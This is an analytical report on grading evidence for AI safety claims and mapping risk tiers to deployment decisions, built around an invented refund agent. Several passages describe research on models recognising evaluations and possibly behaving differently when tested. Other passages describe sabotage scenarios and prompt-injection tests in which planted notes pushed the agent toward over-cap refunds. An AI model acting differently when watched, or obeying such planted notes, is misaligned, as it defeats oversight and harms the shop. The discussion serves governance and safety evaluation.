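If the evidence becomes invalid, the claim returns to unresolved. If the evidence needs a retest, the claim can stay supported until a fixed deadline, but the team can't use the claim to justify wider permissions. In a review, a person confirms that the evidence still holds.

In the refund example, a major model update invalidates the tests of the over-cap check, because the new model could send requests in a form that the testers never tried. This applies even though the check is supposed to work whatever the model requests. A patch to the prompt doesn't invalidate any of the evidence.

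The table's rules don't account for the combined effect of small patches, a gap Srivastava acknowledges. Twenty small patches can change an agent as much as one major update. An organization could set its own limit on the number of patches before a retest.

Evidence can also go out of date even if the system stays the same, for example because fraudsters learn new tricks. Each record therefore has a review date and may have an expiry date, and permission to operate can't outlast the evidence it depends on.

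### Models that recognise tests

A model that can tell a test from real use might behave better in the test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models make this distinction, using 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model several questions about whether a transcript came from a test, and calculated the probability that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The newest model from each of three companies scored higher than that company's older ones.

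These scores are closer to an upper limit than to what happens in an ordinary test, because the researchers asked the models directly. The real conversations came from public sources and may not resemble any one company's traffic.

Souly and colleagues placed four models in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company, with opportunities to sabotage safety research, and found no sabotage. They also counted how often the models' output included an unprompted remark that the scenario might be a test. This happened in 12.7% of cases for a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 without reasoning and 17.1% with it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5% and 36.3%.

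The simulation was fairly convincing on ordinary coding tasks, where the best model could pick out the simulated session only 62% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The models still found the sabotage scenarios more test-like than real work, which suggests that the unusual task made them recognizable. Souly and colleagues argue that this matters less if the same tasks also occur in real use, since the model would be just as suspicious there. For example, a refund agent encounters real fraud, so a well-made fraud test can resemble its normal work.

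Counting such remarks misses models that recognise a test without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for recognition in the internal activations of six open-weight models. In every model, a simple classifier could separate test prompts from real ones, with a score above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of this awareness. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 also had significant awareness of being evaluated and did not always state it.

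The evidence on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that adding a sentence to each prompt telling the model it was being evaluated greatly reduced the measured bias in almost all the models tested. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who inserted or removed statements about being tested in the reasoning of open-weight models and found at most small effects on their answers. It also cites experiments that altered models' internal sense of being tested, with effects that varied in size and even direction. A model might also behave worse in a test because it has worked out that its actions there have no real consequences.

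If a model can recognise a test, how much that should lower the grade depends on what the claim relies on. If a server refuses every refund over the cap, the model can't get around the cap by behaving differently, so the grade should stay the same. If the claim relies on the model's own choices, such as never bending the refund rules to please an angry customer, a clean result from a recognisable test should count as partial support at most. Results from live work or shadow mode could raise the grade.

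The shop can also repeat the *Value Leakage* experiment by running the same cases with and without a sentence about evaluation. If the agent behaves differently, the claim should drop to unresolved. Unchanged behaviour is only mildly reassuring, because the agent may have recognised the test both times.

When a model recognizes that it is being tested, this most weakens claims about rare and serious misconduct, for which staged tests may be nearly all the evidence. Heidari and colleagues report that one outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested. The evaluator in effect left the claim unresolved.

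### Safety cases

A claim about a whole system usually rests on several kinds of evidence, such as a code review, 60 attempted attacks and a staff drill, that can't be measured in the same unit. A safety case connects this evidence in a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It has a main claim at the top, narrower claims beneath it and evidence for each.

For the refund agent, the main claim might be that over-cap refunds won't cause a serious loss. The shop could argue that the server check blocks such refunds, that every payment has to go through the check, and that staff would quickly stop any payments that got past it. Attack tests provide evidence for the first of these points, a review of code and permissions for the second, and drills for the third.

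If the main claim depends on all of its parts, its grade can't be higher than the lowest grade among them. Sun and colleagues apply this rule to the intermediate steps in an agent's argument. They exempt the final result, which their system checks separately, because the work can be correct even when the argument for it is poor.

The parts of a safety case can depend on one another. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 makes separate claims about the company's prior expectations, the results of its alignment assessment, and the model's inability to undermine that assessment. Its discussion of the third claim includes whether the model can recognize when it is being tested. If that claim failed, the good results in the assessment would be much less informative.

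Stating confidence in the whole argument is harder than grading its parts. Suppose a case needs three statistical claims, each established at 95% confidence. The joint confidence is at least 85%, however their errors are related. With 20 such claims, the same calculation gives a lower bound of zero.

Safeguards that can fail for the same reason create a similar difficulty. Two safeguards that fail 10% and 20% of the time will fail together 2% of the time if they are independent, but could fail together up to 10% of the time if they depend on the same login service. Srivastava recommends using the wider range unless someone has shown that the safeguards are independent.

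Some doubts can't be defensibly quantified. No number of trials can show that the team has listed every way to lose money, and an engineer's judgement is still not a measurement when it is written as "95%". Errors can also pass from one safety case to the next. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 bases part of its argument on the model being no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. A mistake in the earlier assessment would weaken the later one too. A single confidence figure would hide this dependency, so a reviewer needs to see the weakest claims and the open doubts separately.

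### Grading the refund agent

The table grades six claims about the agent that pays after a clerk approves. The first five rows use Srivastava's synthetic results, and the last row is invented. The final column shows the grades after a major model update but before any new tests.

| Claim | Evidence | Grade | After the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| A planted note can't make the agent request an over-cap refund | 3 of 20 notes did | Contradicted | Unresolved |
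| At most 10% of forced over-cap refunds complete | 0 of 60, independent reviewer | Supported | Unresolved |
| At most 10% of attempts to see another customer's data succeed | 0 of 60, independent reviewer | Supported | Supported until the retest deadline |
| No unauthorised refund ever completes | None from production-like conditions | Unresolved | Unresolved |
| Staff reliably stop a failure in time | 10 of 10 drills | Unresolved | Unresolved |
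| At most 5% of complaints get a wrong recommendation | 0 errors in 120 past complaints, all in English | Partly supported | Unresolved |

The drills get a lower grade than their results might suggest because there were only ten of them and nobody had set a minimum success rate beforehand. The two-sided interval for the success rate extends down to 69%, so the claim would be supported if the shop had set a minimum of 60%.

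The recommendation claim has enough trials, since 120 clean results give an upper bound of 2.5% on the failure rate, but it is only partly supported because half the customers write in Spanish. Test recognition is a small concern because the cases are real complaints that look much like the agent's daily work.

After the update, the first claim moves from contradicted to unresolved because the failures came from the old model. The new model may resist planted notes or be more vulnerable to them.

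The two "supported" grades hold only for the pilot's 10% ceiling. If the tolerated rate were 1 in 1,095, the same 60 clean trials would leave the over-cap claim unresolved.

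## Turning tier and evidence into an action

The matrix below is the author's illustration, and nobody has tested it. To use it, the shop finds the row for the system's risk tier at the requested scope and the column for the lowest grade among the safety claims that the case for deployment relies on.

| Risk tier | Supported | Partly supported | Unresolved | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Deploy | Deploy with monitoring | Limited pilot | Reduce scope and repair |
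| Medium | Deploy with monitoring | Reduce scope | Request evidence | Reject or roll back |
| High | Deploy with senior approval | Reduce scope, but only if a safeguard blocks the harmful pathway | Request evidence, with no live use | Reject or roll back |

In the low-risk row, mistakes do little harm and are usually reversible, so the shop can learn from live use. It doesn't have to end the deployment even when evidence contradicts a claim about the system. For example, if tests show that a refund recommender misjudges complaints about damaged goods, the shop can send those complaints to clerks and keep using the recommender for the rest while engineers repair it.

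In the medium row, a system with partial evidence runs only where the evidence applies, such as on complaints in English. In the high row, limiting use this way isn't enough, because even a few cases could include a severe one. Evidence for an unresolved claim in that row has to come from sandbox tests, past cases or shadow mode.

The standard for "supported" must also be stricter in the high-risk row. Greater potential harm calls for a lower tolerated failure rate, and showing a lower rate takes more trials without a failure.

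### The refund agent in the matrix

The next table applies the matrix to five requests, using the tiers and grades from the earlier sections. The tiers are based only on money.

| Request | Tier | Deciding grade | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend refunds, 300 cases a day | Low | Partly supported | Deploy with monitoring |
| Pay after approval, 15 cases a day for 30 days | Low | Unresolved | Limited pilot |
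| Pay after approval, 300 cases a day | Medium | Unresolved | Request evidence |
| Pay after approval, 1,644 cases a day | High | Unresolved | Request evidence, with no live use |
| Pay alone, 300 cases a day | High | Contradicted | Reject |

The recommender's accuracy claim is only partly supported because its tests were all in English. Since clerks make the decisions, the shop can still launch it for everyone and check the Spanish cases more closely. A major model update would make the claim unresolved, and the shop would have to cut the recommender back to a pilot until someone retested it.

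The three middle rows concern the same agent and evidence, but the volume changes the tier. At 300 cases a day, the shop has no evidence that unauthorised refunds never complete, hasn't set a pass mark for its staff drills, and hasn't measured how many wrongful refunds its clerks catch. A useful request for evidence would specify what would settle each point. For example, if the shop set the pass mark at 90%, 29 new drills without a failure would be enough on the one-sided bound.

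The pilot covers 5% of the tickets. At 15 cases a day, the expected loss without safeguards is $10,950 over a full year and $900 over the 30 days, so the tier is low and the matrix allows a pilot the same size as the one in Srivastava's example. Reducing the volume lowers the tier only because the total loss is the sum of many small refund losses. If a single case could cause severe harm, the tier would stay high however few cases the pilot covered.

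The agent that pays refunds on its own fails because it relies on Srivastava's broad claim that a planted note can't override refund policy, which his synthetic tests contradicted. The other versions don't need this claim. If a clerk approves each payment, the server check stops refunds over the cap and the clerk has a chance to catch wrongful refunds below it. Without the clerk, only the model's judgement prevents a fraudster from getting a refund just under the cap, and the tests showed that a planted note can change that judgement.

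### Prohibitions, contradicted claims, then the cell

The shop should check for prohibitions and vetoes, and then for contradicted claims, before looking up a cell. This order prevents good evidence on one point from outweighing a serious problem on another.

The EU AI Act prohibits some uses of AI, such as social scoring, and no test result can justify deploying a system for them. Other prohibitions cover an outcome, such as completing an unauthorised refund. Under Srivastava's rules, a team can't deploy a system, whatever the business benefit, if the evidence shows that it violates such a prohibition or doesn't settle whether it does. The team may still be able to run a restricted pilot.

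An outcome prohibition can accidentally become a permanent ban, because no number of clean trials can prove that something will never happen. The shop should write down in advance what evidence would satisfy the prohibition. For unauthorised refunds, this might be a formal check of the server code and a fixed period of live operation in which someone reconciles every payment.

A veto belongs to a person with authority over one kind of harm, such as the head of privacy. For high-consequence systems, Srivastava requires the record to cite separate specialist assessments of security and privacy where those are in scope. Good results from payment tests don't replace a missing privacy assessment.

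Contradicted claims come next because an average would hide them. Of the six claims graded earlier, two are supported, one is partly supported, two are unresolved and one is contradicted. If the shop scored these grades 3, 2, 1 and 0, in that order, the average would be about 1.7, which rounds to "partly supported". The agent that pays alone could then qualify for a reduced scope, even though tests have contradicted a claim its safety depends on.

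A team can remove a contradicted claim from its case if another safeguard covers the same harm. In Srivastava's example, the claim about planted notes stays refuted on the record, but the pilot goes ahead because the server check stops the payment. The team should record the substitution and the reason for it. Otherwise, it could drop any claim that turned out badly.

Srivastava has a four-level scale for deciding how far a team can rely on a safeguard:

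- L0: the safeguard exists.
- L1: someone has reviewed its design and confirmed that the model can't get around it.
- L2: tests have measured its effectiveness, and it met thresholds set beforehand.
- L3: an independent party has verified those measurements.

A safeguard against a high-consequence harm must reach at least L2 and is expected to reach L3. A server check that engineers have reviewed but never tested with attacks is at L1, so it couldn't replace the contradicted claim.

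The shop looks up the cell only after that. If many systems are waiting, it could use quick automated scores to decide which to review first, but not to fill in the grade. *When Does an Added Planning Capability Create Operational Value?* tested a similar shortcut on supply-chain planning. A quick diagnostic picked the same option as the full evaluation in 55.0% of cases, and an option with practically the same cost in 79.5%. The paper therefore accepts the diagnostic for deciding what to review first, but not for approving anything.

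### Five published mappings

Five published schemes also use harm and evidence to choose an action. MIL-STD-882E covers software in US defence systems, and the FDA's draft covers AI that supports regulatory decisions about drugs. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, covers AI in federal agencies. The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is for developers of the most capable models. Srivastava's R-BED can apply to any configured system.

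| Scheme | What determines the action | What happens when evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|
| MIL-STD-882E, software | Severity and degree of software control | Finish the safety work or seek formal acceptance of the risk |
| FDA draft | Model influence and consequence of the decision | Rely less on the model, test more, add controls, change the model, or drop the use |
| M-25-21 | Whether the use is high-impact and meets minimum practices | Stop the use, unless a waiver or pilot exemption applies |
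| EU code | Whether the risk is acceptable with a safety margin | Withhold, restrict or withdraw the model, or add safeguards, then reassess |
| Srivastava's R-BED | Consequence class and status of each claim | No deployment if the consequence is high; restricted use only with a proven control |

The military standard and the White House memorandum let a named official approve a system despite a gap in the evidence. The standard treats unfinished safety work as a high risk for index 1 software and, as Whitford points out, a "serious" risk for index 2 software, and an official can formally accept either. By analogy, an untested agent that pays without approval at 1,644 cases a day would be a high risk, and one that pays after approval would be a serious risk, even if no test had found a fault in either. Whitford argues that programmes that test only the requirements tagged as safety-related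 should be recording such risks for all their index 1 and 2 software.

This makes missing evidence visible to senior officials, but it doesn't stop the deployment. An official willing to accept the risk can approve software that nobody has fully analysed.

M-25-21 is stricter in this respect. It classes an AI use as high-impact if the output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had until April 2026 to adopt minimum practices for these uses, including testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring and human oversight. An agency must stop a high-impact use that doesn't comply. Its chief AI officer can waive a practice for a specific system, but has to explain in writing why following it would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. Pilots of limited size and duration can be exempt if they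 meet certain conditions.

Under the military scheme, an official accepts the remaining risk, while an agency's AI officer has to show that carrying out the missing practice would do harm. A refund team that had merely run out of time for testing could ask for acceptance under the military scheme but would have no grounds for a waiver under the agency scheme.

The other three schemes expect the team to change the system or its use until the evidence is good enough. The FDA's draft gives a drug company five options if its model isn't credible enough for the risk. The company can bring in other evidence so that the decision depends less on the model. It can test the model more rigorously or add development data. It can also add controls, change the modelling approach, or revise or abandon the intended use.

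Adding other evidence is an unusual option because it lowers the standard the model has to meet. In the agency's example, a model alone decides which trial participants go home. If a doctor also examined each participant, the model would have less influence and would need less evidence to support it. The shop does something similar when it requires a clerk's approval again, provided the clerk really checks the complaint. The options come from the January 2025 draft, and a final version may change them.

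Under the EU code, developers define risk tiers in advance and then judge whether each risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for uncertainty about their tests and safeguards. They may proceed only if the risks are acceptable. Because of the margin, a result that would be acceptable from a trusted test may be unacceptable from a poor one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* explains that signing the code is one way for developers to show compliance with the EU AI Act.

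R-BED is more permissive than the illustrative matrix for both lower and high consequences. For lower consequences, an unresolved claim doesn't prevent deployment by itself unless it concerns a prohibition, whereas the matrix allows at most a limited pilot. Srivastava's refund agent is in the high-consequence class even at 5% of tickets, because he counts the exposure of another customer's data as irreversible. He still allows the pilot because tested server controls block both the over-limit refunds and the data leaks. If the shop's tiers also counted data leaks, the agent would be in the high tier, and the matrix would allow no live use until the shop had settled every unresolved claim it relied on.

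Srivastava adds a requirement that the matrix lacks. For every high-consequence harm, and for any system with authority to act at scale, the team must describe at least one severe but plausible scenario and assess whether the organisation could withstand it. Until then, whether the organisation could withstand such a loss is unresolved, however low the expected loss. Suppose fraudsters share a successful wording overnight, and all 1,644 of the next day's cases are false claims that each cost the shop $200. The shop would lose $328,800 in a day, more than the $300,000 it tolerates in a year. A daily limit on total refunds, enforced by the payment server, would prevent this, but the shop would see no reason to add one if it looked only at its average annual loss.

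The newer schemes are largely unvalidated. Srivastava lists seven hypotheses about R-BED and has tested none of them. One is that different reviewers would assign the same statuses more often than they would by chance. Another is that the rules would block decisions that experts consider unsupported without blocking many that they consider sound. He has released software that implements part of the method, but its tests show only that the code follows the written rules.

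Researchers could test a matrix by giving reviewers the evidence that existed before past deployments. Half would use the matrix and half would rely on their own judgement. The researchers would then compare both sets of decisions with what happened later. The test would measure false releases better than false restrictions, because nobody knows how the systems that companies held back would have performed.

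### Who may decide

Riskier systems usually need approval from more senior officials. Under the current edition of the military standard, catalogued as the U.S. Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), separate Defense Department instructions determine who may accept which risks. In a 2015 version of those instructions, a high risk had to be accepted by the component acquisition executive, the official in charge of buying for a whole service or agency. Officials further down the hierarchy could accept lower risks.

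The shop could let the support manager approve low-tier systems, the head of payments medium-tier ones and the finance director high-tier ones. If a decision is beyond someone's authority, that person escalates it, and the system's permissions stay as they are in the meantime.

The approver should not be the person who built the system. Builders usually want their work to launch, and they may have become used to its weaknesses. An approver who has to ask why 60 trials are enough may notice an assumption that the builders stopped questioning. For systems with high consequences, Srivastava separates the approver from both the evaluation owner and the business owner. An evaluation owner who was also the approver would be judging their own tests, and the business owner usually benefits from the launch.

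An independent approver who doesn't understand the system may refuse everything or approve everything, and a company with five employees may have nobody independent to ask. Such a company could pay an outside reviewer for high-tier decisions and let colleagues approve each other's low-tier systems.

### Exceptions that expire

Any organisation will sometimes need to depart from its matrix. Srivastava requires each exception to have a written reason, a named approver and an expiry date, and an exception never changes the grade of a claim.

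In an invented example, the shop has a backlog of refunds after the holidays. The matrix requires more evidence before the agent can pay 300 approved refunds a day, but the head of payments allows it for 14 days. The expected loss from unsafe attempts over that period, before safeguards, is $8,400. Her entry lists the unresolved claims, the backlog as the reason, the amount she is prepared to lose and the permission's end date. The payment server should enforce that date, because a busy team may forget it.

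If she wants to continue after 14 days, she has to decide again with whatever evidence the shop has by then. Someone should also count the renewals, because if the shop renews the same exception four times, either the matrix is too strict for this kind of system or the team is avoiding the tests.

Ordinary approvals also need an end date. Srivastava's illustrative defaults limit an authorisation to 90 days for the most closely monitored systems and a year for the least. New information can require an earlier decision. According to AcqNotes' *Element 7 Accept Risk and Document*, if accident reports or user feedback show that a risk is higher or lower than people believed, the military standard requires the responsible authority to accept the revised risk.

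People often cite insurance to argue for an exception. If the shop's policy covers payment fraud, the head of payments might say the risk is gone. Srivastava records insurance as a transfer of the loss, because the fraud still happens and somebody still pays for it. For the same reason, the shop's matrix should not allow exceptions to prohibitions, even if a manager asks for one during a busy month.

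### Go/no-go procedures at frontier developers

The developers of the most capable models publish frameworks that describe how they decide whether to release a model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, first published in December 2025 by researchers at SaferAI, assesses the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion range from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. One or two researchers assigned the first scores, and two others reviewed them for consistency.

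Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing commitment on each criterion would have scored 54%.

Go/no-go procedures were the strongest part of the companies' decision-making. Ten of the 12 companies scored at least 50% on them, and Anthropic, OpenAI, G42, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon each scored 75%. These six clearly defined when a model may proceed and who decides. xAI and Cohere each scored 10%.

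The inputs to those procedures were much weaker. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. None scored above 10% on setting measurable thresholds for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards). No company scored above 50% on committing to halt development if its safeguards proved insufficient, and eight scored 25% or less. A framework can therefore name who makes a decision and still give outsiders little basis for predicting it. In terms of the matrix, the companies have named some of the actions but haven't precisely defined the rows and columns.

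Senior executives also have wide discretion. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decisions, including whether to accept remaining risks, and can decide without its internal safety advisory group. A board committee can review those decisions and the board can reverse them, which is why OpenAI scored 90% on board oversight. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide. SaferAI could not tell from the company's framework whether that officer's role is to make decisions or to challenge them. Seven companies scored 0% on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive risk officer was also 0%.

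Some frameworks make the required safeguards depend on what competitors do. In the version of its framework that SaferAI scored, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer had released a similarly dangerous model without equivalent protection, because its own model would then add little risk. Google DeepMind's framework also allows comparison with competitors. This argument is somewhat persuasive for a single release, but if every company follows it, each can cite the others as a reason to lower its standards.

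These scores measure published commitments, so a company with good internal practices and a short framework would score badly. A company can also publish commitments and not keep them. xAI's framework committed it to sharing evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, a public summary of a model's properties and test results. The scores also depend on the researchers' judgement, and the assessment discloses that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third overall.

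Companies can also rewrite a framework instead of making an exception to it. Google DeepMind's second version said that the company's safety case "will be updated" through further testing and revised threat models, but the third said that it "may be updated if deemed necessary". xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several commitments and dropped a commitment to have outside testers attack its safeguards. The assessment found no clear justification for these changes. Anthropic published extensive reasons when it removed its commitment to pause unilaterally in the February 2026 version of its policy, which came too late to affect the scores. Outsiders can dispute published reasons, but when a company changes "will" to "may" without explanation, they can't tell whether it did so because of experience, for convenience or because a release was about to miss the old standard.

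## Why weak evidence counts in favour of restriction

The illustrative matrix treats an unresolved safety claim as a reason to restrict the system. An organisation that follows this rule will sometimes hold back a sound agent only because nobody has tested it enough. A small decision model shows what else has to be true for the rule to make sense.

### Three options and their values

Suppose the shop can deploy the refund agent fully, deploy it with restrictions, or withhold it. Full deployment brings a benefit *B* over some period, and with probability *p* it causes a serious harm that costs *L*. Restricted deployment keeps a share *b* of the benefit and leaves a share *r* of the expected harm. The expected values are:

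- Full deployment: *B* − *pL*
- Restricted deployment: *bB* − *rpL*
- Withholding: 0

The numbers below are invented unless a source is named. Let *B* = 1, *L* = 100, *b* = 0.6 and *r* = 0.1. One serious harm then cancels out a hundred periods of benefit, and the restrictions remove 90% of the expected harm but also 40% of the benefit.

| Probability of serious harm | Full deployment | Restricted deployment | Best option |
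|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.59 | Deploy fully |
| 0.59% | 0.41 | 0.54 | Restrict |
| 1% | 0 | 0.50 | Restrict |
| 5% | −4.00 | 0.10 | Restrict |
| 10% | −9.00 | −0.40 | Withhold |

Full and restricted deployment are worth the same when *p* = (1 − *b*)*B* / ((1 − *r*)*L*), which is 0.4/90, or about 0.44%. Restricting and withholding are worth the same when *p* = *bB*/(*rL*), which is 0.6/10, or 6%. Restriction is best between those two values. This range exists only if *b* is larger than *r*, so a restriction is worth having only if it keeps a larger share of the benefit than of the harm.

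Suppose one agent has a long record and its *p* is known to be 0.3%. Another is barely tested, and its *p* is either 0.1% (with probability 0.9) or 2.1% (with probability 0.1). The second agent's average *p* is also 0.3%, so full deployment is worth 0.70 for both agents and restricted deployment is worth 0.57. Only the average matters, because each extra percentage point of *p* lowers an option's value by the same amount. Uncertainty alone therefore doesn't justify restriction in this model.

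### How weak evidence raises the average

Weak evidence can raise the average. An estimate of 0.1% can be too high by at most 0.1 percentage points but too low by several. Suppose the engineers' estimate of 0.1% assumes that every payment passes through the server check. If there is a 10% chance that this assumption is wrong, and *p* would then be 5%, the average is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5%, or 0.59%. This average supports restriction, even though the engineers' estimate supports full deployment.

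The average also depends on what the reviewer believed before the tests. Suppose she first treats every value of *p* as equally likely, and each clean test is as informative as a whole period of live use. Her average is 1/62 (1.6%) after 60 clean tests, so she should restrict, but it falls to 1/302 (0.33%) after 300, when she should deploy. A colleague who knows of many similar agents that ran without trouble would start with a much lower average and might reasonably deploy after 60. Much of the disagreement over untested systems comes from these starting beliefs, and the record of similar systems is often the best evidence for setting them.

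### Developers who know more than reviewers

Missing evidence can suggest that a system is unsafe if the developer chose what to show. Suppose an outside supplier offers the shop an agent that has a 10% chance of being unsafe (*p* = 5%) and is otherwise safe (*p* = 0.1%). Tests are cheap, so suppliers of safe agents present good results 80% of the time, while suppliers of unsafe ones do so 20% of the time. A reviewer who receives no results should raise their estimate of the chance that the agent is unsafe from 10% to 31%. The average *p* rises to 1.6%, and the value of full deployment falls from 0.41 to −0.61.

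This inference is weaker when testing is expensive. A small supplier with a safe agent may have no results because it couldn't afford the tests. If suppliers of safe and unsafe agents were equally likely to lack results, the reviewer couldn't infer anything about an agent's safety from missing results.

Suppliers also have different stakes. If a supplier receives the whole benefit but bears only a fifth of any harm, its own *L* is 20, and it prefers full deployment until *p* reaches 2.2%, five times the boundary for everyone together. Aven (2016), in *Risk assessment and risk management*, describes this problem in the Norwegian oil industry, where operators must set their own criteria for acceptable risk. He reports an argument, based on expected utility, that the authorities should set them instead, because an accident also causes losses that the operator doesn't bear. *Options, Quasi Options,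 and the Opportunity to Develop a Resource* similarly finds, in a model of investment that damages the environment, that private decision-makers invest more than is best for society.

Restricting a system while claims about it are unresolved also gives its supplier a reason to test, since the supplier needs test results to win wider use. If unresolved claims led to deployment instead, a supplier who suspected a fault would do better not to look for it. This argument is strong when a supplier seeks approval from a customer or regulator. It is weaker for a shop that built its own agent, because the shop pays for every bad refund and so already has a reason to test. Even then, some of the harm from a data leak would fall on the shop's customers.

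### Releases that nobody can undo

Comparing averages also isn't enough when someone can learn more about *p* but can't undo a release. Take the agent whose *p* is 0.1% with probability 0.9 and 5% with probability 0.1. Assume the benefit and the expected harm build up evenly over the period, and the shop can learn the true *p* after a tenth of it.

An irrevocable full release now is worth 1 − 0.59, or 0.41. If the shop waits, it loses a tenth of the period but then releases the agent only if *p* is 0.1%. Waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.90, or about 0.73. It is better even though an immediate release has a positive expected value and the shop is indifferent to risk.

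*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) developed this argument for wild land that a developer can't restore after building on it. If people may later learn how valuable the land is in its natural state, leaving it alone for now has an extra value, called quasi-option value. For the refund agent, waiting a tenth of the period and learning nothing would be worth 0.37. Learning adds 0.36 to that. The delay itself loses 0.04, so the shop gains 0.32 over immediate release. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) explains that quasi-option value corresponds to the value of learning, here 0.36. The option value that Dixit and Pindyck use for business investments corresponds to the net gain, here 0.32.

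The OECD lists three conditions for quasi-option value, the benefit of delaying a decision: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. Without an opportunity to learn, delay only costs money. An organisation that waits for more evidence but runs no tests is worse off than if it had decided at once.

If the shop can withdraw the agent, it does better to release it and learn during use. The first tenth is then worth 0.1 × 0.41, and the total is about 0.77. Waiting would be better only if the average *p* were above 1%, because the trial period would then have a negative expected value.

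Restriction improves on both plans. The shop can start with the restricted version and, once it knows *p*, either widen the deployment or keep it restricted.

| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Full release, irrevocable | 0.41 |
| Restricted release, never reviewed | 0.54 |
| Wait a tenth of the period, then release or withhold | 0.73 |
| Full release, then keep or withdraw after a tenth | 0.77 |
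| Restricted release, then widen or keep restricted after a tenth | 0.79 |

Which of the last two plans is better depends on how fast the shop learns *p*. A restricted agent handles fewer or easier cases, so the shop may take longer to learn *p* from it. If learning took two tenths of the period instead of one, the restricted start would be worth 0.76, slightly less than the withdrawable full release.

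Waiting is also less attractive when a restricted version is available. When the only alternative is an irrevocable full release, the shop gains 0.32 by waiting. If it could instead restrict the agent permanently, which is worth 0.54, it would gain only about 0.20 by waiting and then choosing among all three options. Hanemann (1989) warned in *Information and the concept of option value* that some conclusions about option value need modification when partial development is possible.

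How far the argument applies therefore depends on whether the shop can withdraw the system. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, can't get them back from everyone who copied them. A shop can switch off a refund agent within minutes, but that won't recover money already paid to fraudsters or customer data already leaked. Irreversibility matters only for serious losses, so the shop can ignore a lost $20 refund even if the loss is permanent.

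Withholding an AI system can also have irreversible costs. The OECD notes that money spent on specialised equipment is often impossible to recover, and the same may be true of money spent on precautions. If the shop hires and trains a large refund department because it doesn't trust the agent, it won't get that money back when the agent turns out to be safe. If it instead dismisses its clerks on the day the agent goes live, it will have nobody to do the work should it need to withdraw the agent.

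### Severe harms and risk aversion

So far, we have assumed that every serious harm causes a loss of 100. Suppose instead that 1% of them cause a loss of 10,000 each. The average loss is then 199, and both boundaries fall by about half, to 0.22% and 3.0%. A rare catastrophe can account for half the expected loss, and a short test is unlikely to include one. Weak evidence about severity is therefore a reason for caution for the same reason as weak evidence about *p*, because it raises an average.

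Some people would also give a large accident more weight than its expected number of deaths implies. *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* compares a 1 in 1,000 chance that 1,000 people die with a 1 in 10 chance that 10 people die. The expected number of deaths is one in both cases, but there are moral reasons to regard one as more serious than the other, and supporters of precaution give priority to preventing the large, improbable accident.

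For a business, the usual reason is that it can't survive some losses. Suppose the shop has reserves of 150 and values money logarithmically, a standard way to represent risk aversion in which each further loss hurts more than the last. If the restrictions make serious harm ten times less likely, restriction is now best when *p* is between 0.27% and 3.7%, instead of between 0.44% and 6%. The shop becomes more cautious, but equally so about the well-tested agent and the barely tested one with the same average *p*. Risk aversion makes large losses count for more, but it doesn't make weak evidence count against a system in a single decision.

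Uncertainty about *p*, the chance that a deployment causes serious harm, is a reason for restriction when the same unknown *p* applies to many deployments. Suppose a supplier sells one agent to 1,000 shops. If *p* is known to be 0.59%, about six shops will suffer serious harm. If there is instead a 90% chance that *p* is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 5%, there is a 90% chance that about one shop will suffer serious harm and a 10% chance that about 50 will. The expected number is the same, but a supplier or insurer that could pay for six failures and not for 50 has a good reason to restrict the agent until it knows which value of *p* is correct. This argument is strongest for widely used models, because a flaw in one affects all its customers at once.

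A stricter approach is to decide as if the worst plausible value of *p* were true. At 5%, full deployment is worth −4 and restricted deployment 0.1, so the shop should restrict. The weakness of this rule is that it ignores how likely the worst value is. The shop would have to restrict even if the chance of that value were one in a million, as long as someone still called the value plausible.

A similar complaint applies to arguments from catastrophe. If tiny probabilities count, anyone who describes a large enough disaster can block any project. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. *Big bang, low bar*, which compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, considers the objection reasonable in general and would rely on the expertise of those raising the concern. It also argues that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. That argument is somewhat persuasive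 for the most capable models, although the claimed probabilities also rest on expert judgement. It doesn't apply to a refund agent, because the shop can roughly list and cap its worst losses.

One way to avoid such arguments is to ignore every risk below a fixed probability. *Against the De Minimis Principle* distinguishes ignoring a risk from accepting it. Patients may accept a high risk of side effects because a drug helps them, but only after considering that risk, whereas a cut-off removes a risk before anyone compares harms and benefits. A cut-off also allows small risks to add up unnoticed. If the shop ignored every failure with a probability below 0.1%, it would ignore ten separate failures of 0.09% each, even though their combined probability of about 0.9% is high enough to call for restriction.

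### Aven's rule on weak knowledge

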